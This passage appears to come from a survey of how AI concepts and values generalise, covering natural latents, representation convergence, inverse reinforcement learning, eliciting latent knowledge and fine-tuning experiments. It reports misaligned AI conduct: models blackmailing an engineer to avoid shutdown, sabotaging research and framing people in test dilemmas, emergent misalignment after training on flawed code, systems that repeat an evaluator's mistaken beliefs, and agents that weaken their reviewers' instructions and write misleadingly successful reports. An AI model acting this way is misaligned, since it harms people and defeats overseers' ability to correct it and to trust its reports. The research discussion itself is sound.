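This is a stronger result than de Blanc's method could give, because it covers models that nobody has built yet. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the result to check whether a concept is likely to carry over to the next theory. An alignment researcher might hope to state a machine's goals in terms of natural latents, so that the goals would still refer to something after an ontology shift.

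### What the guarantee leaves out

The human concept has to be the natural one. If only the machine's concept is natural, the guarantee is that the machine's concept can be derived from the person's, but the person's may not be derivable from the machine's, because the machine may have discarded whatever distinguished the two.

Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated with certainty from each observation, and the observations are independent once that quantity is fixed. Suppose a person is happy half the time, and their face and voice each match their real mood 90% of the time, with independent errors. Face and voice are then independent once mood is fixed. But seeing only the face leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about mood, and the same is true of the voice, so neither comes close to determining it. There is no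 exact natural latent in this example, because every combination of face and voice sometimes occurs.

Combining observations can help. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 and last 500 rolls of a die as two large observations, because either half gives a good estimate of the die's bias. Likewise, if two groups each contained eleven independent signs of mood, either group would leave less than 0.004 bits of uncertainty about the mood. Happiness might therefore be almost natural over a month of someone's life even if it isn't over a photograph.

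This depends on errors in the signs remaining independent. A factory that builds robots with all 22 signs of happiness would break the correlation between the signs and the mood. The theorem applies when both agents make the same predictions about what they observe and divide those observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. It doesn't guarantee that the agents will keep making the same predictions, or that a latent that is natural today will still be natural after a powerful agent has changed the world.

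Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that even when a translation exists, the agents would still have the hard work of establishing which words refer to which natural latents.

The theorem does not show that human values are defined over natural latents. The goal "keep this room at 20°C" probably is. But before the *Causby* ruling, nobody could have worked out how much of the sky a farmer owned by examining one part of the world and then checked the answer against another. Hu uses Pluto to illustrate that a concept's boundary can move. When astronomers stopped calling Pluto a planet, any machine that had matched their old concept perfectly would have had to change its concept too.

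### Whether networks come to represent the world alike

Wentworth and Lorell believe that minds tend to converge on similar concepts in practice, and they draw part of their evidence from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, called its *representation*. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether both place the same items close together, although they can't compare the lists number by number. Huh and colleagues find each item's nearest neighbours in both networks and measure what fraction the networks share.

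Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that could do more tasks represented images in more similar ways. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures a vision model represented as similar. Huh and colleagues propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they call the *platonic representation* after Plato's ideal forms.

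One reason Huh and colleagues give for convergence is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. Each new task rules some out, much as each newly labelled kind of picture ruled out half the concepts that fitted the wolf classifier's training. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to contain the best representation, if there is one. But they add that different senses carry different information. Touch reveals an object's shape but not its colour, so there is no reason to expect a network that received only touch data to converge on a representation that includes colour.

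The measured agreement was well above chance but far from complete. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one vision model and one language model on the original test of 1,024 picture-caption pairs. On average, the two models shared between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 of a neighbour expected by chance.

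Researchers have since disputed how much of the convergence is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that bigger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Bigger networks tend to represent each item with a longer list of numbers, which raises some similarity scores even between unrelated networks. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to score highly by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their captions, recalculated the best match, and counted only similarity above that level. After this correction, similarity in the overall arrangement of the items rose much less with network size. Different networks still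 placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those items did not match.

Koepke and colleagues also questioned the use of nearest neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, two networks may agree on an item's nearest neighbour simply because nothing more similar is available. In a much larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car at the same angle, while a language model matches the caption with one about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed about as similar as before. The researchers concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that, among more recent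 language models, better models were no longer more similar to vision models.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once, because their local measure used only which items were related, while their global measures also depended on distances. The paper therefore compared the shortest networks of links that connect all the items, which it treated as a global structure, and ignored the lengths of the links. More capable models shared more of these links, but the trend flattened when the links also had to have similar lengths.

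In the most recent contribution, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the dispute to some tests being stricter than others. If one network stretches distances unevenly but keeps their order, every item keeps the same neighbours, but a test that compares distances will give a lower score. They also criticise the evidence on each side. In one family of language models, correcting the best match over all layers turned a strong upward trend with model size (0.68) into a strong downward one (−0.85), and they argue that the correction itself can produce such a reversal. Part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues observed occurs because ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a larger collection. About 88% of the shared links in the test by You and colleagues joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so that test was mostly local. Shi and colleagues leave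 open whether networks converge globally.

The unresolved part matters more for goals than the agreed part. Two systems that share broad categories will agree about typical cases, which training usually covers, but their treatment of a new case may depend on distances. In the earlier example of two prototypes, changing the unit of height moved a new item from one category to the other. Two networks with the same neighbours but different distances could disagree in the same way.

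It is also unclear what the networks are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on the target. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlations, and recommends studying how a system uses its representations in its tasks. Most of the tests have used pictures and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) says that researchers have largely not explored whether the hypothesis extends to models that predict the effects of actions, which an agent would use to pursue a goal.

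### Comparing machines with people

Machines could also converge on concepts that differ from ours. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 language models against classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. They grouped the items by the models' representations and compared the groups with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. A model with 340 million parameters reached 0.60 and did as well as some models a hundred times larger.

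The models did much worse on typicality. People judge an orange to be a more typical fruit than a squash, for example. For most models, the correlation with such judgements was below 0.2. If people extend a category from its prototype, a model with the right members but the wrong prototype may extend it differently.

Abstract concepts are harder to compare, because one can't point to justice as one can to a robin. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models a list of 293 abstract nouns and asked what came to mind for each. Someone thinking of "art" might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. They sorted the answers into four types: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and word association. For each word, they measured how closely each model's mix of types matched the human mix.

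No model's correlation with people was above 0.38, whereas two groups of people would be expected to correlate at about 0.97. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. The models relied too much on word association and mentioned emotions too little, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. In this experiment, the models resembled one another much more than they resembled humans.

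When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate words directly on dimensions such as emotion, the best models' correlation with human ratings came within about 0.1 of the correlation between people. So the models had most of the relevant knowledge but used it differently when they weren't asked for it directly. This is only indirect evidence about how a model would extend "happiness" to a new case, because listing associations is different from deciding what falls under a concept. Still, it suggests that developers shouldn't rely on a questionnaire to find out which concept a model will use when it acts.

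### How unmatched concepts distort inferred values

Differences between a person's concepts and a machine's can also mislead the machine about what the person wants. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a method of working out someone's reward function from their behaviour. An observer watches a path ζ, considers various reward functions R, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) · P(R) / P(ζ).

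To calculate P(ζ | R), the observer needs to know how someone with reward function R would behave. People often plan with a simplified picture of the world, which Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) call a *construal* in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. The standard assumption, however, is that people choose nearly the best actions given how the world really works. A pedestrian who doesn't distinguish the bike lane from the pavement may wait in the bike lane to cross, and an observer who ignores construals could conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

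The main example is a walker who wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard she can reach only by cutting through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will infer that she prefers the restaurant.

An example with invented numbers shows how confident this observer can become. Suppose the walker goes to her favourite place 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both, and that she makes three trips in different neighbourhoods. On one trip, she can reach the bakery by the street, and she goes there. On the other two, the bakery is behind an unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant.

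| What the walker prefers and knows | Probability of her three trips |
|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows about the doors | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Prefers fast food, knows about the doors | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't know | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Prefers fast food, doesn't know | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer that considers only the top two rows will be 90% sure that she prefers fast food. Each further trip of the same kind to the restaurant will multiply the odds by nine, so more data will make the mistake worse. An observer that starts with all four possibilities equally likely will be 83% sure that she prefers the bakery. But an observer that allows for her ignorance can still be wrong. If it is initially 99% sure that she knows about the doors, it will give the bakery only an 18% chance.

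Rane and colleagues also give an upper bound on how much the mistake can cost. Let T describe what each action really leads to, and let T̃ describe what the person thinks it leads to. The difference in value between a policy learned with construals and one learned without them is at most

γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁.

Here γ is a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count, |R|max is the size of the largest reward, and the last factor is the largest disagreement about the outcome of any one action. The possible loss therefore grows quickly as future rewards count for more.

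For the walker, this bound is too loose to be useful. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the part before the last factor is 90. She expects walking into the unlocked door to leave her outside, but it would take her in, so the last factor has its maximum value of 2. The bound is then 180. But with these rewards, every policy's value lies between −10 and 10, so the gap can't exceed 20. An upper bound also can't show that a loss occurs, so the simulations matter more.

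In the simulations, light blue gaps in dark blue blocks stood for unlocked buildings. When the walker understood the gaps, an observer that jointly inferred her reward and construal did about as well as the standard observer. When she didn't understand them and her favourite goal was often closed off, the standard observer inferred the wrong preference with high confidence. The joint observer inferred the right one, even though only one of her three visits was to that goal.

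Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. In each of the three easier scenarios, 98% or 99% answered correctly, compared with 70% in the difficult one. Across the scenarios, people's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint observer's and 0.757 with the standard observer's.

These correlations come from only four scenarios, so they are weak evidence about how people reason in general. The instructions also told participants that the gaps were hard to see and that walkers might not be paying attention to them. The study therefore shows that most people can allow for someone else's ignorance when reminded of what that person may have missed, but not that they would do so without the reminder.

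The joint observer had the same help, because the researchers programmed in the one feature that a walker might overlook. They acknowledge that real situations have countless features and that a hard-coded list wouldn't be enough. A machine that watches people who don't apply for financial aid would have to consider that they may not know about the aid, may not understand the form, or may think the aid is meant for someone else.

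The machine's model of the world may also be less complete than the human's. Suppose a householder hurries out of a kitchen because a carbon monoxide detector has gone off, though there is no smoke or smell. A robot with no concept of the gas might infer that the householder dislikes kitchens.

### Confusing means with ends

In a later paper, *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues make the general case that people and machines must align their concepts before they can try to align their values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), another follow-up, suggests that even shared concepts wouldn't be enough. It points out that inverse reinforcement learning reveals only what people prefer, not why. Someone may value a vaccination only because it prevents an illness. A machine that had learned to value vaccinations for their own sake might keep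 giving them after the illness had died out.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a related result for a small example. If people judge situations by what those situations will lead to, a standard method of learning rewards will mix the value of the means into the reward for the end. An agent that maximises the learned reward then performs very badly on the true reward, and even slight mixing can cause this. The means is then a proxy for the end, and a capable agent can find a way to produce the means without the end.

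### Eliciting latent knowledge

Developers could avoid many of these mistakes if they could ask a machine what it believed and trust the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, including those about things developers can't observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem in 2021, and Friedl and colleagues later stated it formally.

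"Latent" here means hidden from whoever is asking. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. Developers can also build better instruments, but some facts will always stay hidden from them, so they can't directly reward a system for correct answers about those facts.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish *truthful* answers, which are correct, from *honest* ones, which give what the system considers most likely. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report is honest without being truthful. So is a referee who overrules a correct report because he wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes. If a system is capable enough and its observations settle the question, its best guess will always be right, so rewarding truthful answers would amount to rewarding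 honest ones.

But someone has to decide which answers are true. In the formal model, an *evaluator* gives the system 1 point if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise. An *evaluation simulator* is a system that answers every question with what the evaluator would believe.

Under Theorem 5.1, if an evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* during training, meaning mistakes that the system can predict, then every robustly capable agent will be an evaluation simulator. Suppose a weather-reporting system has to say whether the sun was shining. The system and the evaluator both have the measurements, but neither saw the sky. The evaluator assumes that every dry day is sunny, although cold, still, dry days are foggy 70% of the time. A system that answers "no sun" on those days will usually be right but will never get a point. Saying "sun" gets the highest reward, so any system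 that is optimal in training must say it, and making the system more capable will only make it better at repeating the evaluator's mistake.

Unpredictable mistakes are less harmful. If the evaluator knew the truth but recorded it wrongly at random 10% of the time, "no sun" would match the record on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of those days, and the honest answer would still earn the most.

Theorem 5.1 describes a kind of misspecification, because the feedback was wrong from the start. Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one under some other conditions. "Say what is true" and "say what the evaluator will believe" then earn the same reward throughout training. By Lemma 1, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may therefore produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. For instance, the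 evaluator's rule about dry days might be correct everywhere the developers collected data, but the system later receives reports from near a volcano, where ash blocks out the sun on dry days. The system may detect the ash and still answer "sun", because the evaluator would think so.

The theorem shows that training that depends only on an agent's behaviour can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show that simulators are common. It also doesn't cover feedback based on what happens inside the network, which Friedl and colleagues suggest providing through interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings.

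Economists have designed mechanisms that reward honesty, but these don't solve the problem either. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the auctioneer hands over the object every time, whereas a trained system has to keep answering honestly after the rewards have stopped. The training must therefore change what the system pursues.

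### When the machine has no such variable

Both theorems share Lemma 1's assumption that the human and the agent have a common set of variables. Under this assumption, "Was the sun shining?" refers to something in the agent's model, and the only doubt is whether the agent will report it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu called the failure of this assumption *ontology mismatch*. Friedl and colleagues leave this problem for later work and ask what it would mean for an agent to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its model.

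Natural latents offer a partial answer. Suppose the system models the atmosphere as flows of energy and has no variable for sunshine. Suppose also that it makes the same predictions about two parts of the world as people do, and fully explains how those parts are related. If sunshine is a natural latent over those parts, then it is a function of the system's variables. An honest answer about sunshine therefore exists, although the developers still need to get the system to calculate it. If sunshine isn't a natural latent, there may be several reasonable ways to translate it into the system's variables, or none.

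Ontology mismatch may also make an evaluation simulator more likely, though neither theorem addresses this. To report the truth, the system would have to translate from its own model into human terms, whereas it could predict the evaluator by modelling the evaluator's judgements, which are already in human terms and which training rewards it for matching. A learning method biased towards simple solutions might learn this prediction more easily than the translation, particularly if the evaluator follows simple rules.

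Some questions have no true answer for the system to report, because people haven't settled the concept. Suppose that during the early heart operations, someone had asked a machine whether a patient whose heart had been stopped was dead. The machine might have known everything about the patient's heart and brain. An evaluation simulator would have said "yes" if its evaluator still defined death as the heart stopping. A more useful answer would have been that the heart had stopped, that the brain could recover, and that people had never needed the word "dead" to distinguish a stopped heart from a brain that couldn't recover.

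## How trained values extend to new cases in language models

A machine that learns from human writing is less likely to lack a human concept altogether. A language model is first *pretrained* to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of books, articles and web pages. Much of that text is about what people mean by words such as "happiness", "death" and "property", including the cases they argue over. Developers then *fine-tune* the model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples so that it behaves like an assistant with certain values. The classifier that confused happiness with smiling learned only from labelled photographs. A language model already has a fairly good concept of happiness before fine-tuning begins, but fine-tuning still has to get the model to act on that concept.

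### Knowing what is right and doing it

A model *has* a concept if it can sort cases by it correctly when asked, and is *guided by* the concept if its actions depend on how it would sort them. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, measured the difference by presenting the same situation to a model in two ways. One of the 248 scenarios concerns Dana, who works in hospital administration. The average emergency room wait was 38 minutes, but the state pays a bonus if the average is below 30, and the bonus funds three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should record 38 minutes. When the prompt put the model in Dana's place, it recorded 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

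The model acted against its own judgement in about a fifth of the scenarios. It did so less often in matched versions where an irrelevant detail replaced the incentive. Some of the gap between its judgements and actions may arise because the model could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter. But the matched versions had the same restriction, so it can't explain why the incentive made the gap larger. Reasoning about the stakes before acting brought the model's actions closer to its judgement, and an equally long task with no moral content helped less.

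Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the gap too. The test detected no gap in Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built from the same pretrained Llama model. Both models started with the same concepts, so their later training must have determined whether those concepts guided their actions.

Honesty and success at the task often go together, but these scenarios test models under pressure that separates them. Another set separated a rule from its purpose, because obeying a written approval procedure would harm someone who wasn't present. When they reasoned first, OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, were *more* likely to obey the procedure. Llama-3.1 tended instead to contact the person who gave approvals, and reasoning had only about a seventh as large an effect on it as in the earlier scenarios. So reasoning first may make a model more likely to follow a stated rule in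 cases where people would want an exception.

People don't always act on their stated values either. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models and 47 Americans a questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, then asked them to choose between actions in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The correlation between the values they professed and the values they chose was only 0.41 for the people and 0.32 for the models, though each correlation compares just ten pairs of numbers, one for each value. A separate test more directly addressed the difference between having a concept and acting on it. Four of the models identified which action best expressed a given value with an average accuracy of 88.7%. Accuracy fell when the models had to act as someone who held the value, by up to 6.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

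On average, the models' choices in the dilemmas correlated with people's at 0.99. Correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, while every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or more. The models had all learned something like the average person's priorities, rather than varying as people do. The average is a good guide to an unstated preference that nearly everyone shares, but when a preference is unsettled, a model that gives everybody the average answer is settling a question that people still disagree about. The dilemmas were also ordinary ones that people often discuss online, so they don't test any of the four kinds of novelty.

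Human writing describes both what people do and what they think they ought to do, and a model could be guided by either. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) addresses this by asking a model whether it is right to report someone, whether people would do so, and whether the model itself would. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to be more rigid in their moral judgements than people, and that the gap between their judgements and their actions widens sharply when they work as autonomous agents.

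### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on tasks unlike its training examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. The models lied about facts, praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

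Every training example was a request for code, so the kind of task was a background feature in the sense used in earlier sections. "Write flawed code" and "be an assistant that harms people" both fit those examples. The second rule is much broader, but it may not be more complicated for a model trained on thousands of descriptions of villains. One interpretation is that the training changes the character, or *persona*, that the model adopts as an assistant. Only the spread to other behaviour was misgeneralisation, since the researchers had trained the model to write flawed code.

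Dubiński and colleagues examined three remedies that other researchers had proposed. The first mixes the bad examples with good ones, and the second trains the model on good examples afterwards. The third, *inoculation prompting*, tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that context, to make it less likely to adopt a bad character in general. All three reduced or eliminated the misbehaviour on standard test questions, but the models still misbehaved when a question resembled the bad part of their training.

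In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on harmful examples that all involved fish and harmless ones that never did. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip. It did as well as the original model on a truthfulness test that didn't involve fish, so it hadn't just become less competent. As with flawed code, the bad behaviour carried over when the test changed a background feature, the type of request.

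Another experiment mixed flawed code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data, so bad conduct always appeared with code and good conduct with conversation. A conversational question that asks for a code-like format breaks this correlation, much as a fox on snow does for the wolf classifier. GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time when questions had no special format, but more than 20% of the time in the code-like format for several of the mixtures. In a related experiment, models trained first on flawed code and then on 10,000 good conversations still showed the effect.

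Good behaviour in conversations is evidence that a model hasn't learned to always behave badly, but it doesn't rule out that the model has learned to behave badly when a request looks like code. Similarly, the wolf classifier's results on daytime pictures couldn't establish how it labels night ones.

Inoculation prompting had a related weakness. It worked on standard questions for three datasets, one of which trained the model to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler. But later instructions similar in form to the original could bring back the misbehaviour, even if they meant the opposite. This effect was smaller when the model learned from its own answers or from examples that included reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues point out that their experiments are small and artificial. In ordinary training, though, any bad examples are also mixed with good ones, so passing a standard test is weaker evidence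 than it seems.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that finding and deleting bad training examples often works surprisingly poorly. The paper studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned by imitating a "teacher" model's answers and had picked up odd traits, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Perhaps the replacement answers counted as evidence against the traits, while deletion left nothing to counter the teacher's remaining answers. Engels and Nanda don't know which properties of the remaining data carry the traits. Without knowing which features of the examples a model is learning from, a developer can't tell which ones to vary.

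### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Good behaviour can also spread beyond its training examples. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models from several companies sometimes took extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of training would stop this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude models.

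Kutasov and colleagues attribute the Claude 4 models' bad behaviour in the dilemmas mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all the safety examples were conversations in which the model had no tools, but in the dilemmas it worked as an agent that could send emails and take other actions. They suggest that the model then fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story about an AI. It behaved even worse if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The absence of tools and the name "Claude" had both been background features of its training.

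The obvious remedy was to train on dilemmas similar to the test. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three tests that involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training text is measured in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words.

| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
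| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is striking because every example showed an assistant refusing to do something very similar to what the test tempted it to do. The assistant could have refused for many reasons, some of which may not have applied in the test. Answers that explained the model's ethical reasoning narrowed down the possible reasons.

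In the advice examples, the *user* faced the dilemma and the model only had to give good advice. The tests change two background features, since the model faces the dilemma itself and can act. Training on the advice examples needed about 1/28 as much text as training on near-copies of the test. It also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour, whereas training on near-copies had not reduced misalignment on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on near-copies, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

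The quality of the advice seems to have mattered more than its subject. In the last step of preparing the data, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the trained model took misaligned actions 19% of the time, only slightly less often than with no further training.

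Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behaved admirably. This training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. But the models gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, so they had not fully adopted the character described in the documents.

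In a further experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to harmless-behaviour exercises, though the tools were never useful for the task. This produced a small but significant improvement on the dilemmas. The change is similar to moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels, because the absence of tools was no longer constant across the exercises.

### Documents that did not help

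OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a similar idea. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the aligned action in some situation. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that chose the misaligned action, and a third on neither set. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning by reinforcement learning.

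On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In conversations, both sets of documents tended to make the model behave slightly better than with no documents, and on one test the misaligned documents helped more. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, the three copies did about equally well on average. The documents affected behaviour most on tests that shared the most features with them, and the effect weakened as the background features changed.

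OpenAI suggests that reading about either kind of alignment failure may make such failures more noticeable to the model, which could then learn good behaviour more easily. This is only a guess, but it would explain why documents with opposite morals had similar effects.

The two companies' results don't directly contradict each other. Both sets of documents gave reasons for the AIs' choices, so the presence of reasons can't fully explain the difference. But the Anthropic documents described the character that the model was meant to have, and the models' later training included some examples of harmless behaviour. The OpenAI models had no safety training after training on the documents. Documents may give a model a concept of a good AI that it acts on only if later training makes it do so.

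In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a *model spec*, a developer's description of how a model should behave, before fine-tuning them. They found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the documents described different specs. The fine-tuning examples underdetermined the models' values because they fitted both sets. The earlier documents determined which set each model learned, much as an early goal continued to influence the maze agents. The difference can appear only where the two sets of values call for different behaviour, so the relevant novelty is a broken correlation.

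Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team can examine the internals of Anthropic's models, but the assessment summarises experience rather than the results of a controlled experiment.

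Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more positive result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent training methods to correct ten faults, including deception and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The best methods reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

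Public tests already measured these faults well, and the new tests measured the same faults in different forms, which is a fairly mild change of background features. Lindsey's remark and this result are compatible if training generalises well to new examples of a fault that developers have defined, but much less well to situations they haven't thought of.

### Predicting what else will change

Developers would need such experiments less if they could predict how training on one value would affect the others. The effects aren't always intuitive. For example, training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, according to work cited by Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*.

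Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time. Their main comparison covers 49 values with enough of both kinds of training data they used. They tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values favoured different actions. Most good actions serve several values at once, so these scenarios test what the models do when values that usually favour the same action conflict.

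Let a be a model's score for some value before fine-tuning on a different value, and a′ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The effect is

- (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and
- (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

If training on honesty raised a model's score for fairness from 0.6 to 0.8, the effect would be 0.5, because that is half of the possible improvement. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 would give −0.5.

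The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how much training on one affected the other, with a rank correlation of only 0.05. The network's internal activity was the best predictor. For each value, the researchers compared the activity for answers that supported the value with the activity for answers that opposed it. When these differences were similar for two values, training on one tended to strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.45.

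No measure of similarity could have reached 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect fairness more than training on fairness affects honesty. Liu and colleagues calculate a maximum of about 0.89. Even allowing for this, 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and Brown and Young could predict their maze agents' preferences more precisely from a description of the training alone. The difference between 0.45 and 0.05 still matters, because developers write and discuss values in words, and the words are almost no help in predicting which other values the training will change.

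The pattern of similarities between values was much the same in all the models, with an average correlation of 0.84. This fits with the evidence that networks come to represent the world in similar ways, but the way they relate values need not match the way people do. If every model treats two values as closely related when people regard them as unrelated, all the models will extend trained values in the same unexpected way.

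### Agents in everyday use

Most of these experiments give a model a short scenario. Agents on long tasks meet stranger situations, and their goals are harder to determine. The tool-using agents that relied on superficial cues in the prompt, for example, kept a learned habit after it stopped being useful. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that language agents also overgeneralise from benign interactions.

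Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes how an AI that launches other AIs to review its work sometimes gives them instructions that make their reviews much less critical. AIs also sometimes produce write-ups that convince reviewers the AI has achieved something when it hasn't, occasionally even when the reviewer has been told to look for that type of cheating.

The essay tentatively explains the weak instructions as an extension of a general tendency to downplay problems. Misspecification could produce this tendency if training rewarded reports that sounded successful. Its spread from an AI's own reports to its instructions for others would then be a further generalisation that nobody intended. If the model never had to arrange its own review in training, having to do so is another change in a background feature. But these observations come from everyday use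 and don't rule out simpler explanations, such as the agent being bad at writing instructions for reviewers. The essay also finds that AIs review work reasonably well in fairly straightforward cases when a person asks them to be critical, which is some evidence against that last explanation.

### Whether values generalise as well as capabilities

A model that learns to program in training can usually write programs that nobody has asked for before. People disagree about whether its values will carry over to new cases equally well.

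Yudkowsky and Soares argued in 2025 that an AI with the wrong goals may behave well as long as good behaviour is the best available way to achieve them, and stop when it gains a better option. The factory agent that ignored smoke, for example, was harmless until it gained control of the filter. If this is right, good behaviour in current models is weak evidence about more capable ones, because being more capable partly means having more options.

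A related argument is that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. A false belief about how computers work will cause failures in many different tasks, so training keeps correcting it. A wrong goal may cause no failures in training, and if human raters make predictable mistakes, training may even reward it. The same asymmetry led Armstrong to expect values to be harder to extend than beliefs.

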